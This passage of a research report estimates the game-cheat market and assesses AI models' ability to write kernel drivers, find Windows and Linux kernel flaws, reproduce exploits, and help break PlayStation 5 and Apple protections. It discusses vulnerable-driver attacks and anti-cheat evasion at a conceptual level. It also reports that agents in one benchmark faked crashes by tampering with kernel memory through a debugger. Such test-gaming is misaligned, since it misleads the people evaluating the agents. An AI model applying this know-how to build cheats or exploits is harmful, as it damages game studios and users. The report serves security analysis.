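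*The Cheating Industry* (ActiveFence, 2022) gives the highest figure, about $29 billion, but this is the revenue that game companies lose, not cheat sales. Irdeto, another security vendor, shows how one can reach this number by multiplying a $37 billion market for online games by the 78% of players who told a survey that cheating puts them off a game. This calculation makes the absurd assumption that every such player would otherwise spend the average amount and now spends nothing.

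The figures from China measure actual trade but are hard to compare. *China's market for gaming cheats tops US$293mil despite crackdown* (Ye, 2020) reports Tencent's 2020 estimate of the domestic market for cheat software on phones and PCs, with prices from less than $1 to $450. Speakers at a Shenzhen industry summit in 2026 gave a figure five times as high in yuan. But their figure covers the whole "video game black market", which may include much more than software, so it is not good evidence of fivefold growth.

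Intorqa, a company that sells intelligence about cheats to game publishers, produced the figure the industry now quotes most. It modelled 15 games using published bans, player numbers and cheat prices. AFJV's *La triche dans le jeu vidéo* (2026) reports that Intorqa combined three estimation methods and ran 10,000 simulations to reflect the uncertainty. Intorqa then added a separate estimate for related services, based on more than 70 marketplaces.

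| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year | Cheat sales by 80 websites |
| Tencent, in Ye | Over 2 billion yuan ($293 million) a year | Cheat software in China, 2020 |
| Shenzhen summit, in ChinaTechNews | Over 10 billion yuan ($1.38 billion) | China's "video game black market", 2026 |
| Intorqa, in AFJV | $3.53 billion a year (range $2.08 billion to $5.75 billion) | Cheat subscriptions for 15 games |
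| Intorqa, in AFJV | $8.5 billion a year (range $5.1 billion to $13.8 billion) | Those subscriptions plus accounts, boosting, virtual goods and spoofers |
| ActiveFence | About $29 billion | Revenue that game companies lose |

Intorqa's central figure for cheat sales alone is about 50 times the top of the range from Collins and colleagues. The two estimates agree closely on price but differ on the number of customers. Dividing the revenue estimated by Collins and colleagues by their number of buyers gives about $35 per buyer a month, and Intorqa found an average of $34 for common cheats, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Video game cheat economy grows into USD $8.5bn giant* (2026). At $34 a month, Intorqa's sales figure implies about 8.7 million subscribers at any one time, while Collins and colleagues estimate at most 174,000.

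Intorqa's inclusion of mobile games and online role-playing games explains little of the gap, because shooters and battle royale games make up 61% of its total. Its use of bans may explain more. The 15 games banned an average of 413,000 players a month, and that count presumably includes people with free cheats and bot operators who lose many accounts each. Estimating from bans also requires guessing how many cheaters are never banned.

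Intorqa's figure also seems too high given how many people play shooters. It implies average cheat revenue of $362 million per shooter, or almost 900,000 subscribers at any given time. The studio Bohemia Interactive once guessed that only 1% of online players would pay to cheat, according to PC Gamer's *Hacks! An investigation into the million-dollar business of video game cheating*. At that rate, each shooter would need nearly 90 million players, and few games have that many. The guess is old, though, and the true share may have risen.

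The Birmingham figure is probably too low for the world as a whole. Its researchers call it conservative, and it covers only a sample of 80 websites. Berlik reports that Anybrain's study mentions one vendor that earned about $77 million in 2021 from cheats for a single game. If that is right, this vendor alone took in more than the top estimate for all 80 websites combined. Worldwide, cheat software probably brings in at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and possibly billions.

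The $8.5 billion figure is less certain than its repetition suggests, because Activision took it from Intorqa and van Dijck's "$8 billion" very likely has the same origin. Intorqa's figures also cast doubt on another of Wailes's claims, that there may be hundreds of thousands of cheat developers who each earn far more than a studio's staff. If 100,000 developers shared Intorqa's $3.53 billion, they would average about $35,000 a year before paying resellers. A few thousand well-paid developers would fit the figures better.

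### What easier coding would change

The most likely effect of AI is faster updates, as Wailes describes. Customers may hardly notice, because sellers were already quick. In 2025 sellers had a new version of a Call of Duty cheat ready within a day of its detection, according to Sportskeeda's *Call of Duty cheaters are outsmarting Activision even after ban*. If a studio breaks a cheat twice a month and each repair takes a day, customers can't use it for two days in 30, or about 7% of the time. If an AI agent cut each repair to six hours, that share would fall to under 2%.

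The saving in labour could matter more. If an agent cut the time for a repair from ten hours to two, a developer could maintain five times as many cheats. Many of the extra cheats would probably target smaller games, which previously had too few potential customers to pay for the work. Smaller studios are also less able to respond. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) notes that they often rely on generic anti-cheat services or simple rules.

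Prices should fall by a smaller percentage than coding costs. Suppose a developer costs $8,000 a month and the cheat has 1,000 subscribers who pay $34 each. Development accounts for $8 of each subscription, so halving its cost saves $4. The rest goes to resellers, support and profit. Competition might push prices lower. But Muench, Collins and Chothia found in their data from cheat marketplaces that prices also depend on how strong the game's anti-cheat is.

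With 100 subscribers instead of 1,000, the same developer would cost $80 per subscriber, and the business would lose money. Cheaper coding could therefore bring in small sellers who couldn't afford a developer before. They would still have to win customers' trust in a market with many scams, find a way to take payments, and accept the legal risk. TechSpot's *Activision says the global video game cheat market could be worth* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Activision released footage of somebody serving a legal demand on an alleged cheat maker at home in Ohio. Easier coding gives resellers little, because they never needed to code.

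The number of cheaters may change least of all, because buying a cheat never required skill. A bought cheat costs about $34 a month, while making one with AI costs $20 a month and takes many evenings. Making one will mostly attract people who enjoy the work, can't find a cheat for their game, or want one that nobody else has. They could have a larger effect by giving their cheats away, but the game's studio soon gets a copy of a free cheat too.

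Private cheats could make cheating harder to detect even if the number of cheaters stayed the same. When 1,000 people buy the same cheat, a studio that obtains one copy may be able to identify all of them. If each person had their own program, the studio would have to find every one separately or rely on players' behaviour. This seems a more serious risk to studios than slightly cheaper cheat subscriptions, but it depends on agents being able to produce lasting cheats for beginners, which nobody has publicly shown.

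### The data that would show it

Downtime is the best measure of whether cheats are being updated faster. Muench and colleagues have already used marketplace data to show how strong defences put cheats out of action. Comparing the same measurements from before and after the release of capable coding agents would show whether repairs have sped up. It would help to separate downtime caused by ordinary game updates from downtime caused by detections. Repairs after an update are easier to test, so if agents are responsible, downtime should fall more after updates than after detections.

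To see whether there are more cheat developers, a studio could group the cheats it has collected by the code they share and count the groups. Counting shops would not show this, because many shops may sell the same cheat. The studio could also track the share of banned accounts that used a program found on no other account. A rise would suggest that more people are making their own cheats. Researchers could check the two large forums for an increase in first-time authors and for cheats for small games that previously had none.

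Other changes will make all these measures harder to interpret. Kicevski reports that Activision issued more than 70,000 hardware bans in August 2026 alone and has been tightening its checks on players' PCs. Cheat prices and downtime for Call of Duty could easily rise for that reason even while AI made the coding cheaper. Comparisons between games would help, especially with games whose anti-cheat hardly changed over the period. Studios hold the most useful data but have good reason not to publish it, because cheat makers would read it too.

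## How good are AI models at writing kernel code and finding flaws in it?

A cheat that has to get past kernel-level anti-cheat usually needs its own kernel code, a flaw in someone else's driver, or both. AI models have a stronger record at finding flaws than at writing kernel code, partly because mistakes matter less when looking for flaws. An agent can be worth running even if most of the flaws it reports are false, because someone can discard those reports, whereas one serious mistake in a driver crashes the computer.

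### What driver developers report

*AI Tools for Assisting with Device Driver Development* is a discussion among professional kernel developers on the forum of OSR, a firm that specialises in Windows drivers. One developer asked a model for a seemingly simple piece of a driver and got code that called several nonexistent functions, though their names began with the right prefix for Microsoft's driver framework. Another had seen the same problem in code for file-system drivers. A member of OSR's team, drawing on six months of experience there, wrote that they "would absolutely not trust AI to author" their kernel-mode code.

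The same developers like AI for tasks other than writing the driver itself. At OSR, AI did about 90% of the work on a set of tools that package drivers, send them to Microsoft for signing and collect the results. The team also uses AI to write tests and to review code, though the reviews produce a few real finds among many false alarms. Others suggest giving a model a crash report and asking what to look at next. In all these uses, the output either runs in user mode or goes to a person who can check it.

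A participant wrote that shoddy code matters less in an ordinary program, but "it's fatal for kernel-mode". Many kernel mistakes also depend on timing. For example, while the processor is handling an urgent event, kernel code must not touch memory that Windows may have moved to disk, because Windows cannot fetch it back then. If the data is still in memory, the mistake does no harm, so a driver can pass every test and crash a customer's machine weeks later.

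Suppose a mistake in a driver causes one crash in every 10,000 hours of use. A developer who tests the driver for 100 hours has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A hardware company with a million customers who each use the driver for two hours a day would have 200 crashes a day. A cheat seller with 1,000 customers and the same daily use would have one every five days. A cheat maker can therefore sell code that a professional would refuse to ship.

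In *Efficient Claude Code for Driver Development*, a second OSR discussion, a developer asked Claude Opus 4.7 what a certain permission code meant. The model confidently named the wrong permission and explained it at length. When the developer pasted in the correct list, the model replied with its own list, which contradicted its first answer. Participants in both discussions suspect that the models were trained on too little Windows driver code.

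However, one developer in the first discussion accepts most of the suggestions that xAI's Grok makes about his drivers, and another used AI to generate an entire test driver, which compiled. The newest model named in either discussion is Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since replaced more than once.

Outsiders have had some success too. *Dragging the Microsoft Surface table from 2008 to 2026 with Claude* describes how a security engineer with no experience of Windows kernel development used Claude to build a modern driver for an old touchscreen table. Claude wrote a specification from the original driver, then wrote new code from the specification. OSTechNix reports that the developer Vladimir Varankin had coding agents write a Wi-Fi driver so he could run FreeBSD, a free operating system, on a 2016 MacBook. The driver connects to ordinary password-protected networks but remains experimental.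 In both cases, a driver for the device already existed on another system, and the new one only had to satisfy the device's owner.

### Updating drivers when the kernel changes

*Keeping Up with the Kernel* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on work similar to the repairs cheat developers have to make after game updates. Linux often changes the internal functions its drivers rely on, and developers then have to update the drivers to match. The researchers gave models 316 of these tasks from recent Linux releases and compared the results with Linux developers' own changes.

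In 134 of the jobs, the old driver no longer compiled, so it was obvious that something needed changing. DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each produced code that compiled in 78% to 82% of these, but only 33% to 41% strictly matched the developers' version. Strict matching understates their success because a job can have more than one right answer. DeepSeek got 92 of the 134 right, or 69%, if we count both the patches identical to the developers' and those the researchers accepted after reading them.

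In the other 182 jobs, the old driver still compiled, and the model had to detect on its own that Linux developers now recommended a different method. By the same measure, DeepSeek got 16 of these right (9%), and it changed nothing in 109. Across both groups, 27 of its 162 patches that compiled, or one in six, introduced a new defect. DeepSeek ran with its reasoning switched off, but Claude, with reasoning set high, matched the developers no more often. Nobody tested the patched drivers on real devices.

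Repairing a cheat after a game update is more like the first group. Keeping it hidden is more like the second, because a cheat that has become easier to detect still runs normally.

### The 38-minute kernel

*Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* (Suiche, 2026) seems to contradict the driver developers. Suiche, a security researcher, asked Claude Fable 5 for a version of the Windows kernel in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The model started from an empty directory, planned the parts so that each came after those it depends on, and wrote about 5,100 lines. After 38 minutes of active work, the kernel started in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer, and passed all 14 of its own tests. The model also corrected several of its own mistakes, including one in the handling of hardware signals that could have frozen the machine.

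The tests checked basic functions, such as whether the kernel could allocate memory, whether a paused task slept for long enough, and whether a trivial built-in driver accepted data. The model presumably wrote the tests too, since the project began with nothing. They did not cover real hardware or hostile input, and they couldn't cover outside programs because the kernel had no user mode and no way to load them. They also didn't try the many orders in which simultaneous operations can happen, which is where kernels tend to fail. Fable listed this as the main risk and suggested tools for checking it.

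Making the kernel useful took much longer. Claude Opus 4.8 spent another eight days on it and made about 1,290 edits, compared with 18 in the first session. By the end, the kernel could load some unmodified Windows drivers and run three small Microsoft programs to completion. The Windows command prompt started but could not yet run arbitrary commands. Suiche's post, which his AI narrates, concludes that models now produce such code faster than people can verify it.

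The post treats a kernel as harder to write than a driver because everything else on the machine has to trust it. But a kernel is easier in one respect, because a model that writes the whole kernel can add any function it finds missing. A driver has to fit an existing kernel exactly, and it fails if the model calls a function that Windows does not have. This is probably one reason why a model could build a small kernel in under an hour while professionals still complained about invented functions in simple drivers. Cheat makers have the same problem as the professionals, because their code has to run on the customer's copy of Windows.

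### More than 100 driver bugs for $600

ydinkin's *100+ Kernel Bugs in 30 Days*, published in early 2026, describes a search for flaws in Windows drivers that nobody had examined. He and a partner, Eyal Kraft, collected 1,654 drivers and chose 202 that looked risky. AI agents turned each one into readable code and looked for mistakes in how it handled memory. The two then ran suspect drivers on virtual machines to see whether the flaws crashed Windows, and repeated the tests on a real PC before reporting anything to a manufacturer.

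The project cost about $600, which the authors put at roughly $3 per driver. The cost per flaw depends on what counts as one.

| What the $600 bought | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 202 | $2.97 |
| Findings the agents reported | 521 | $1.15 |
| Flaws the authors estimate to be exploitable | Over 100 | Under $6 |
| Flaws confirmed by hand and reported | 15 | $40 |
| Flaws fixed and publicly catalogued | 1 | $600 |

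The paper puts the cost at about $4 per bug. This figure probably comes from the 369 findings that the agents rated high or critical. The paper counts about 60% of these as false positives, mostly real mistakes in the code that no attacker could practically use. That would leave 148 bugs, at $4.05 each. The "100+" in the title is therefore an estimate, and the firm number is 15.

The $600 also excludes the researchers' time. If two people worked full-time for four weeks at $75 an hour each, labour would add $24,000, raising the cost of each confirmed flaw from $40 to about $1,640. Some of that time went into building a reusable system, so the next 200 drivers should cost less.

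Confirming the findings took much of the work. Many drivers do nothing until they detect the device they were written for, and the researchers did not own most of the devices. They had models write simulated devices that responded just well enough for the driver to start. Confirmation still became the bottleneck once more than 100 findings were waiting, even though the researchers had already left out most drivers with a complicated set-up.

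The $600 also doesn't include the researchers' own expertise. In many cases the test system crashed Windows and appeared to confirm a finding, but the crash had a different cause, and the researchers had to work that out themselves. They also relied on experience to judge which flaws an attacker could use, since they built full exploits for only a few. A beginner who spent the same $600 would have had 521 reports and little idea which were correct.

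### Finding flaws in Windows itself

By November 2026, agents could also do much of the work of confirming flaws. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave seven models the compiled code of twelve Windows kernel components, with no hint of where to look. Each report had to include a program that crashed Windows, and an automated judge reran that program on fresh virtual machines. Of 334 reports, 248 described a flaw that the model had not already reported, 28 were duplicates and 58 failed the check. The researchers corrected only ten of the judge's verdicts.

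GPT-6 Sol found the most flaws, 116, at an average of $37 each in model fees. The averages for the other models ranged from $11 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to $386 for GLM 5.3. After further runs with Sol, the researchers had 146 distinct flaws that still crashed Windows after nine more months of updates. The average run cost about $310, roughly a hundred times what ydinkin spent per driver, but Microsoft's kernel code has had far more scrutiny than an obscure hardware company's.

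Most of the 146 flaws are not severe. The judge classified 82 as only able to crash the machine and 43 as able to leak information, which leaves 21 that might let an attacker take control. In the comparison of the seven models, 54 of the 64 most serious findings no longer worked on the newer version. Microsoft, which also has an AI bug-finding system, had repaired the flaw itself in 48 of those cases. The agents were far from thorough, as they had found at most 58 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed during those nine months.

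These costs may not apply to other companies' drivers. Kim and colleagues chose components that need no special hardware, so they avoided the problem that held up ydinkin and Kraft. Their agents also had the function names that Microsoft publishes for its own code. When they removed the names, Sol found 37% fewer flaws.

### From a published fix to a working trigger

Instead of finding a flaw themselves, attackers can study a published fix, work out what was wrong and attack machines that have not yet installed it. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (February 2026) tested how well an agent could work out what was wrong from the fixes for 100 Linux kernel flaws. All the flaws came from a Google programme that pays researchers for working exploits, so someone had already shown that each could be exploited.

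For each flaw, the researchers gave the agent the fix and a virtual machine running the last version of the kernel without it. The agent could read the source code, write and run programs, and use a debugger, but could not search the internet. It succeeded if an ordinary program it had written crashed the kernel. The researchers checked by hand that each crash came from the right flaw. They counted four cases as failures because the agent had produced a fake crash by using the debugger to alter the kernel's memory or run its functions directly.

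The better of the two models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws in one run, and 64 after the researchers retried the failures. An attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average, so each success in the first run cost about $7 including the failures. The model did almost as well on flaws fixed after its training data ended (52%) as on older ones (59%), so its successes probably did not come only from published exploits in that data.

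The agent did worst on race conditions, flaws that appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way. It reproduced 7 of 24, compared with 49 of the other 76 flaws. Without the developers' notes on each fix, its success rate fell to 39%. *SyzHarness* (2026) later reached 78% on flaws from the same Google programme. It used a model to write the set-up for each flaw, and fuzzing, the automatic testing of huge numbers of inputs, to find the details that triggered it.

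Reproducing a flaw from its fix is much easier than finding it, because the fix shows where to look. It is also easier with Linux, whose source code is public, than with Windows, where an agent has to compare the compiled program before and after the update.

### Where specialists were still needed

Turning a crash into control of the kernel also takes much more work. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked agents to turn known kernel flaws into precise effects an exploit could use, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place in memory. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, completed 14 of 25 Linux tasks but only 1 of 20 Windows tasks. When given a sample program that already triggered the flaw, it completed 23 Linux tasks and 8 Windows tasks. Each agent had one attempt per task and a limited number of steps. Opus 4.6 dates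 from early 2026, so current models would probably do better.

In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) describe using AI to find about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel and turning one into an exploit that won $10,000 from Google. An AI agent worked out the cause of the crash by itself in several hours, but then spent two days failing to get past one of the kernel's built-in protections. A human expert then saw that an unrelated part of the kernel could help. With that idea and some further guidance, the agent finished the exploit.

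Bajaj and colleagues found that most of the flaws their agents suggested in Windows drivers were false and that a person still had to sort them. When the team examined the software inside small devices, the agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth monitoring tool and recommended brands and models. A person also had to handle the devices.

Across these projects, agents did most of the reading and repetitive testing. People chose the targets, obtained the hardware and judged which crashes mattered, and an expert stepped in when an exploit needed an idea the agent hadn't produced. The automated judge that Kim and colleagues built has already taken over much of the checking, at least for flaws that cause a crash. Agents will probably need people's help with hardware for longer.

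### What more flawed drivers would change

Any usable flaw in a signed driver could serve in a vulnerable-driver attack. As ydinkin points out, anyone with administrator rights can install such a driver, even on a PC that never had the product it was made for. Cheaters have those rights on their own machines. Fixing the driver doesn't solve the problem, because the old version is still signed and an attacker can install a copy. Windows or the anti-cheat has to block the old version. None of the security teams ydinkin contacted thought it was their job to ask Microsoft to do that.

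A flaw that only crashes the machine is useless to a cheat maker, and so is one in a driver that does nothing without a device the customer doesn't own. Cheat makers also had flawed drivers to choose from long before AI. If anti-cheats took two months to block each one, a seller would need only six a year, so most of a hundred more would go unused.

A larger supply of flaws would still help sellers because defenders wouldn't know about the new ones. Anti-cheats and blocklists can single out a driver only after somebody has noticed its flaw. When an anti-cheat blocks a well-known driver, several sellers who rely on it can lose their cheats the same day, but a studio would have to find private drivers one by one, as it does private cheats. The seller would still have to hide the rest of the cheat, and an unfamiliar driver on a gaming PC is suspicious in itself. None of these projects traced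 a flaw found by AI to a cheat on sale.

Other attackers may gain more than cheat makers do. Ransomware gangs also benefit from flawed drivers that antivirus products don't yet block. If a flawed driver is already on the machine, an intruder who controls only an ordinary program may be able to take over the kernel without administrator rights, and ydinkin found that most of the flaws work from an ordinary account. A cheater has little need for that because he is already an administrator.

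## Has AI helped people break consoles and chip-level protections?

Games console owners have to break in to reach the kernel, which PC owners can reach as administrators. In September 2026, two people reportedly used AI to find a flaw in the PlayStation 5's hypervisor, a key part of its protection against piracy and tampering. Four months earlier, specialists working with an AI model had built an exploit that worked despite a new protection in Apple's M5 chip. Neither case clearly shows a beginner doing an expert's work. There is no good evidence that AI has helped with attacks on the hardware itself, such as the one on the Xbox One.

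### The PlayStation 5 flaw

Andy Nguyen, a Google security engineer known as theflow0, has been breaking into PlayStations for years. He found a flaw in the PlayStation 4 and, two years later, found the same flaw in the PlayStation 5. He told Vice that Sony had apparently lost its fix while moving to a newer operating system.

In March 2026 Nguyen showed a PlayStation 5 running Linux and playing Grand Theft Auto V. According to *The Famed PS5 Linux Project Lead Quits Over a Premature Exploit Report* (Rudra, 2026), his project used flaws that Sony had already fixed to get past the hypervisor. So it worked only on consoles with old firmware (the built-in system software), versions 3.00 to 7.61.

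Nguyen had also found a hypervisor flaw that still worked on current firmware, but he kept it private because Sony would fix it as soon as it found out. Zwiezen (2026) explains in *Drama Around A PS5 Exploit, AI-Coding, Linux, And GTA 6* that his timing depended on Grand Theft Auto VI. The game was due on 19 November as a download only, and players would need the latest firmware to buy it. If Sony hadn't fixed the flaw by then, they could update, buy the game and still install Linux later. Nguyen planned to release the version that used this flaw in 2027.

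Then a hacker called Jordy found the same flaw, using what he called his "trusty AI clanker machine". It isn't clear which model he used. Nguyen asked him not to report the flaw until the game was out, and Jordy agreed. A few hours later, by Jordy's account, a third person also found it with AI. On 15 September Jordy reported it to Sony through HackerOne, a site where companies pay people for reporting flaws. Nguyen announced the same day that he was leaving the PlayStation 5 scene and stopping all work on the Linux project.

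According to *AI Has Triggered A PS5 Homebrew Gold Rush* (Parker, 2026), Jordy revealed on 14 October that Sony had paid him $50,000. The article also gives 14 October as the date of the report to Sony, but that is a month too late. Sony reserves $50,000 for the most critical console flaws, according to *A PlayStation Console Critical Vulnerability Was Recently Fixed* (De Meo).

Sony has probably fixed the flaw. HackerOne's public data listed the report as closed by mid-October, according to PCWPlus' *Több mint 16 millió forintott fizetett a Sony egy etikus hackernek*. The flaw affected firmware 13.60 to 14.00, according to 3DM's *黑客借助生成式AI发现PS5漏洞 上报索尼获5万美元奖金* (2026), and Sony had released version 14.10 by 20 October. Slashdot's *Developer Abandons 'PS5 Linux' Project After Sony Patches AI-Discovered Exploit* (2026) dates the fix to September, but only in its headline. Rudra's article, which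 Slashdot quotes, treats the fix as still to come.

### Why Jordy reported it

Nguyen blamed people who relied on AI. He wrote that the scene had once been a group of talented researchers but was now "just a bunch of noobs using LLMs" who didn't understand their own hacks. GamesRadar+'s *PS5 Linux dev abandons the project* also quotes him complaining that the finders had agreed to wait but "not a day passed" before they broke the agreement.

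Jordy doesn't deny he made the promise. He says the third discovery changed his mind because it convinced him that more people would find the flaw and one of them would claim the bounty. So the two men mostly agree about what happened but disagree about whether the third discovery released Jordy from his promise.

The bounty system gave him a strong reason not to wait. Parreno (2026) reports in *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* that HackerOne had recently told him two other PlayStation 5 flaws he reported were already on file, so he would get nothing for them. He also cited pressure at home and his mother's serious illness, and Parker reports that he planned to use the money to support her.

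Suppose there was a 10% chance each week that somebody else would report the flaw first. Over the nine weeks until the game came out, Jordy's chance of still being first would have fallen to 39%, and the expected value of a $50,000 bounty to about $19,000. At 1% a week, his chance would have been 91%, and waiting would have reduced the expected value by about $4,000. Two people found the flaw within hours of each other, which is a good reason to think the risk was closer to 10%.

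The nonprofit FULU ran a smaller bounty for using such a flaw to install another operating system on the PlayStation 5, according to Notebookcheck. Donations had raised it from $10,000 to more than $15,000. Sony paid over three times as much, and its bounty didn't require a working Linux system.

Nguyen was angry because he had wanted people to buy the game legally and run Linux too. Many players were angry for the less idealistic reason that the same flaw could have helped them pirate the game. One player told Jordy that he "took GTA 6 away from everyone".

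### Were the finders beginners?

Jordy probably wasn't a complete beginner. Before the hypervisor flaw, he had found two use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. HackerOne already had reports of both, which suggests they were real. He also knew how to get the console's software into a form he could study and how to write a report that Sony would accept.

None of this shows how much Jordy could have done without AI. He may have used a model to find the two earlier flaws as well, and someone can successfully report a flaw without fully understanding it. Nguyen's judgement deserves some weight because he knows the field and had been in contact with Jordy. But he made it on the day he lost months of work, and it was about the whole scene, not only Jordy. There is no public information about the third person's skill.

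Finding the flaw was also only part of breaking the console. A hypervisor restricts the kernel, so an attacker normally needs control of the kernel before a hypervisor flaw is useful. Nguyen's project then needed someone to make Linux run on Sony's hardware. Jordy's bounty is good evidence that he found an important flaw, but not that he could have turned it into something like PS5 Linux.

A lower barrier can mean that beginners succeed at something new or that experts work faster. Jordy's case fits the first meaning only if he could not have found the flaw on his own, and the second if he could have found it eventually. He says that AI found the flaw with no help from anyone else, which suggests that the model did much of the searching. The case most likely falls between the two meanings, with a hobbyist who had some experience finding a flaw that previously only a few specialists would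 have found.

### Three people with the same flaw

According to Nguyen, this was the last hypervisor flaw left. If so, it isn't surprising that everyone found the same one. Had there been 20 flaws, all equally easy to find, two people who each found one would have had only a 5% chance of finding the same one.

The timing is harder to explain. Nguyen had known about the flaw for "a while", and then two more people found it within hours. AI may have made searching so easy that many people were doing it at once, perhaps with the same model, which would tend to lead them to the same places. The third person might also have heard that a flaw existed, which even without details would have suggested that a search was likely to succeed.

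The evidence that Nguyen found the third flaw before Jordy is also weak, because it comes from Jordy and helps to excuse his broken promise. His story has some support, since other people had also found the two earlier flaws before he did.

If this becomes common, console flaws will be harder to keep private for long, as 3DM points out. That would limit one advantage AI might give cheat sellers, because other people's agents could soon find and report the same driver flaws.

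Drivers are a much larger target than a console's hypervisor, though. If two people each picked one flaw at random from the 100 or more exploitable ones in ydinkin's estimate, they would pick the same one at most 1% of the time. Cheat sellers could therefore keep their driver flaws private for longer than Nguyen kept his, even if everyone had the same models. Manufacturers would also need to pay enough to make reporting worthwhile, and few makers of obscure drivers pay close to $50,000.

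### Are more people attacking the PlayStation 5?

Hackers made several other breakthroughs that autumn. On 29 September, Harper (2026), in *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here*, described PS5 Relapse, a public exploit that starts in the console's web browser and gains access to the kernel's memory. Three weeks later, a longtime PlayStation 5 hacker called Gezine showed access to a hidden debugging menu on the newest firmware but did not release his method, according to GamesRadar+'s *Another PS5 jailbreak has seemingly arrived ahead of GTA 6*.

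| Work on the PlayStation 5 | Firmware | What it gave |
|---|---|---|
| PS5 Linux, as of September 2026 | 3.00 to 7.61 | A way past the hypervisor, enough to run Linux |
| PS5 Relapse, September 2026 | 7.00 to 13.60 | Reading and writing of kernel memory |
| The flaw Jordy reported, September 2026 | 13.60 to 14.00 | Running unapproved code in the kernel |
| Gezine's demonstration, October 2026 | 14.10 | Access to the debugging menu |

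Parker describes a "gold rush" of console hackers using Claude, with new tools for playing PlayStation 2 and PlayStation 3 discs, and says the community is divided over AI's use in reverse engineering. This is some evidence that the barrier is lower in the third sense, that more people are trying. But AI's part in Relapse and in Gezine's work has not been confirmed, and Gezine was already an established hacker.

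People had other reasons to attack the PlayStation 5 in 2026. Harper traces much of the activity to the discovery, earlier that year, of secret keys from the first code the console runs. Parker suggests that Sony provoked hackers by deciding to stop making games on disc. The approaching release of Grand Theft Auto VI also gave everybody a deadline. The number of new exploits would therefore have risen somewhat even without better models. A better test would be a comparison with other consoles, where hackers had the same models but no such deadline.

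More exploits would not necessarily lead to more cheating in online games. Sony generally requires the latest firmware for new games, while most public exploits work only on older versions. Harper warns that Sony can also ban the account and console of anyone it catches. Someone who keeps an old console offline to run Linux or pirated games is no threat to other players. An exploit that works on current firmware would be more useful to a cheater, but they would still have to write the cheat and hide it from Sony and the game's studio.

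### Apple's memory protection

Many of the most useful flaws, including Jordy's first two, let a program use memory that it shouldn't. In September 2025, Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement, which it designed to make such flaws much harder to exploit. Part of the protection is built into the chip, so an attacker cannot switch it off just by changing a program.

The system gives each small block of memory one of 16 tags. A program's reference to the block carries the same tag. Each time the program uses the reference, the chip compares the two tags and stops the program if they differ. Neighbouring blocks get different tags, so a program that writes past the end of one block causes a mismatch. When the program gives up a block, the system changes its tag, so the program can no longer use an old reference to reach whatever is stored there next. Apple combines this with software that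 keeps different types of data apart, and with measures to stop attackers from learning the tags.

Guessing is a poor way round this. A random guess has about a 1 in 16 chance of being right, so an exploit that needed three separate correct guesses would work about once in 4,096 attempts. In the kernel, each wrong guess would normally crash the computer.

In May 2026, security specialists working with Claude Mythos Preview took five days to produce a kernel exploit that worked on an M5 with this protection switched on. The exploit used two flaws of familiar kinds, which the model helped find. The specialists' expertise mattered most in getting past the new protection. Work on the Linux exploit by Bajaj and colleagues was divided between people and the model in much the same way.

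Comparing Apple's roughly five years of work on the protection with the attackers' five days is misleading, because the attackers needed only one route through it, whereas Apple has to defend against every flaw in its software. The exploit shows that the protection can fail, but Apple can fix the two flaws with an update, and the protection will still make other flaws harder to exploit.

The case is the best public evidence that experts can attack new hardware protections faster with AI, but it doesn't show how much faster. The team worked seven times as fast with the model if it would otherwise have needed five weeks, but less than three times as fast if it would have needed two. The case provides little evidence about beginners, because the people involved already knew how to attack a kernel and could recognize a promising approach. A later repeat of the Apple work used Kimi K3, a model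 anyone can download, so the result doesn't depend on access to Anthropic's model.

### When the attacker needs a soldering iron

Both of these attacks are software problems, so an agent can read the code, write a test program, see what happens and try again. Markus Gaasedelen attacked the Xbox One's power supply with no reported help from AI. That attack also required custom equipment and the skill to connect it to the chip without ruining the console.

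A model could plausibly have helped with some of this. Current agents could easily read the small amount of code he attacked, write software to control the equipment and analyse the results of failed attempts. But speeding up only part of a project has a limited effect. If someone spends 20 weeks studying the code, four building equipment and 16 running tests, an agent that studies the code ten times as fast cuts the total from 40 weeks to 22. That is less than twice as fast, and the researcher still needs the laboratory.

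Choosing better settings to test could save more time, because tuning the equipment took so many runs. A program can search for those settings without understanding the chip, though it still has to wait for each restart. Even after tuning, if one attempt in 10,000 works, each success takes an average of almost three hours at one attempt a second.

A physical attack is also harder to share. Anyone can download a software exploit, but each person repeating the Xbox One attack must open a console and attach equipment to it. The main exception is when an attack on one machine reveals a secret that all machines share, such as a key that decrypts the system software. One specialist's attack could then let thousands of people study that software, including those whose only skill is running a coding agent.

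There appear to be no published trials of how much current AI models help people carry out fault injection, build DMA devices for cheating, or mount physical side-channel attacks, which work out a chip's secrets from measurements such as its power use. Researchers have used neural networks to interpret such measurements for about a decade, but these are specialised programs that experts train, so the research doesn't show that a chatbot can teach a beginner to take the measurements.

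DMA cheats are the physical attack that matters most to game studios, and AI could affect them sooner than it affects attacks on a chip's power supply. Cheaters can buy the DMA card, so they don't need a laboratory, and much of the remaining work is writing code for the card and the second computer. Agents could help write that code and repair it after game updates, but they can't make the card cheaper or install it in the customer's PC.

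## Why is harmful low-level code hard to tell from legitimate code?

Most of the techniques behind cheats and exploits are dual use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. Honest people also read other programs' memory, write drivers and break into consoles, often using the same code as people with harmful aims. To help them while refusing cheat makers, an AI company has to consider more than the code, such as the target, the person's permission or the eventual use. A model usually has only part of this information.

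### Four pairs of programs

Programmers find mistakes with a debugger, which attaches to a running program, pauses it, and shows or changes what is in its memory. A cheat that reads memory does much the same thing, often through the same Windows functions. Both may target the same game, because a shooter's own programmers debug it, though they have the studio's permission and the cheater doesn't.

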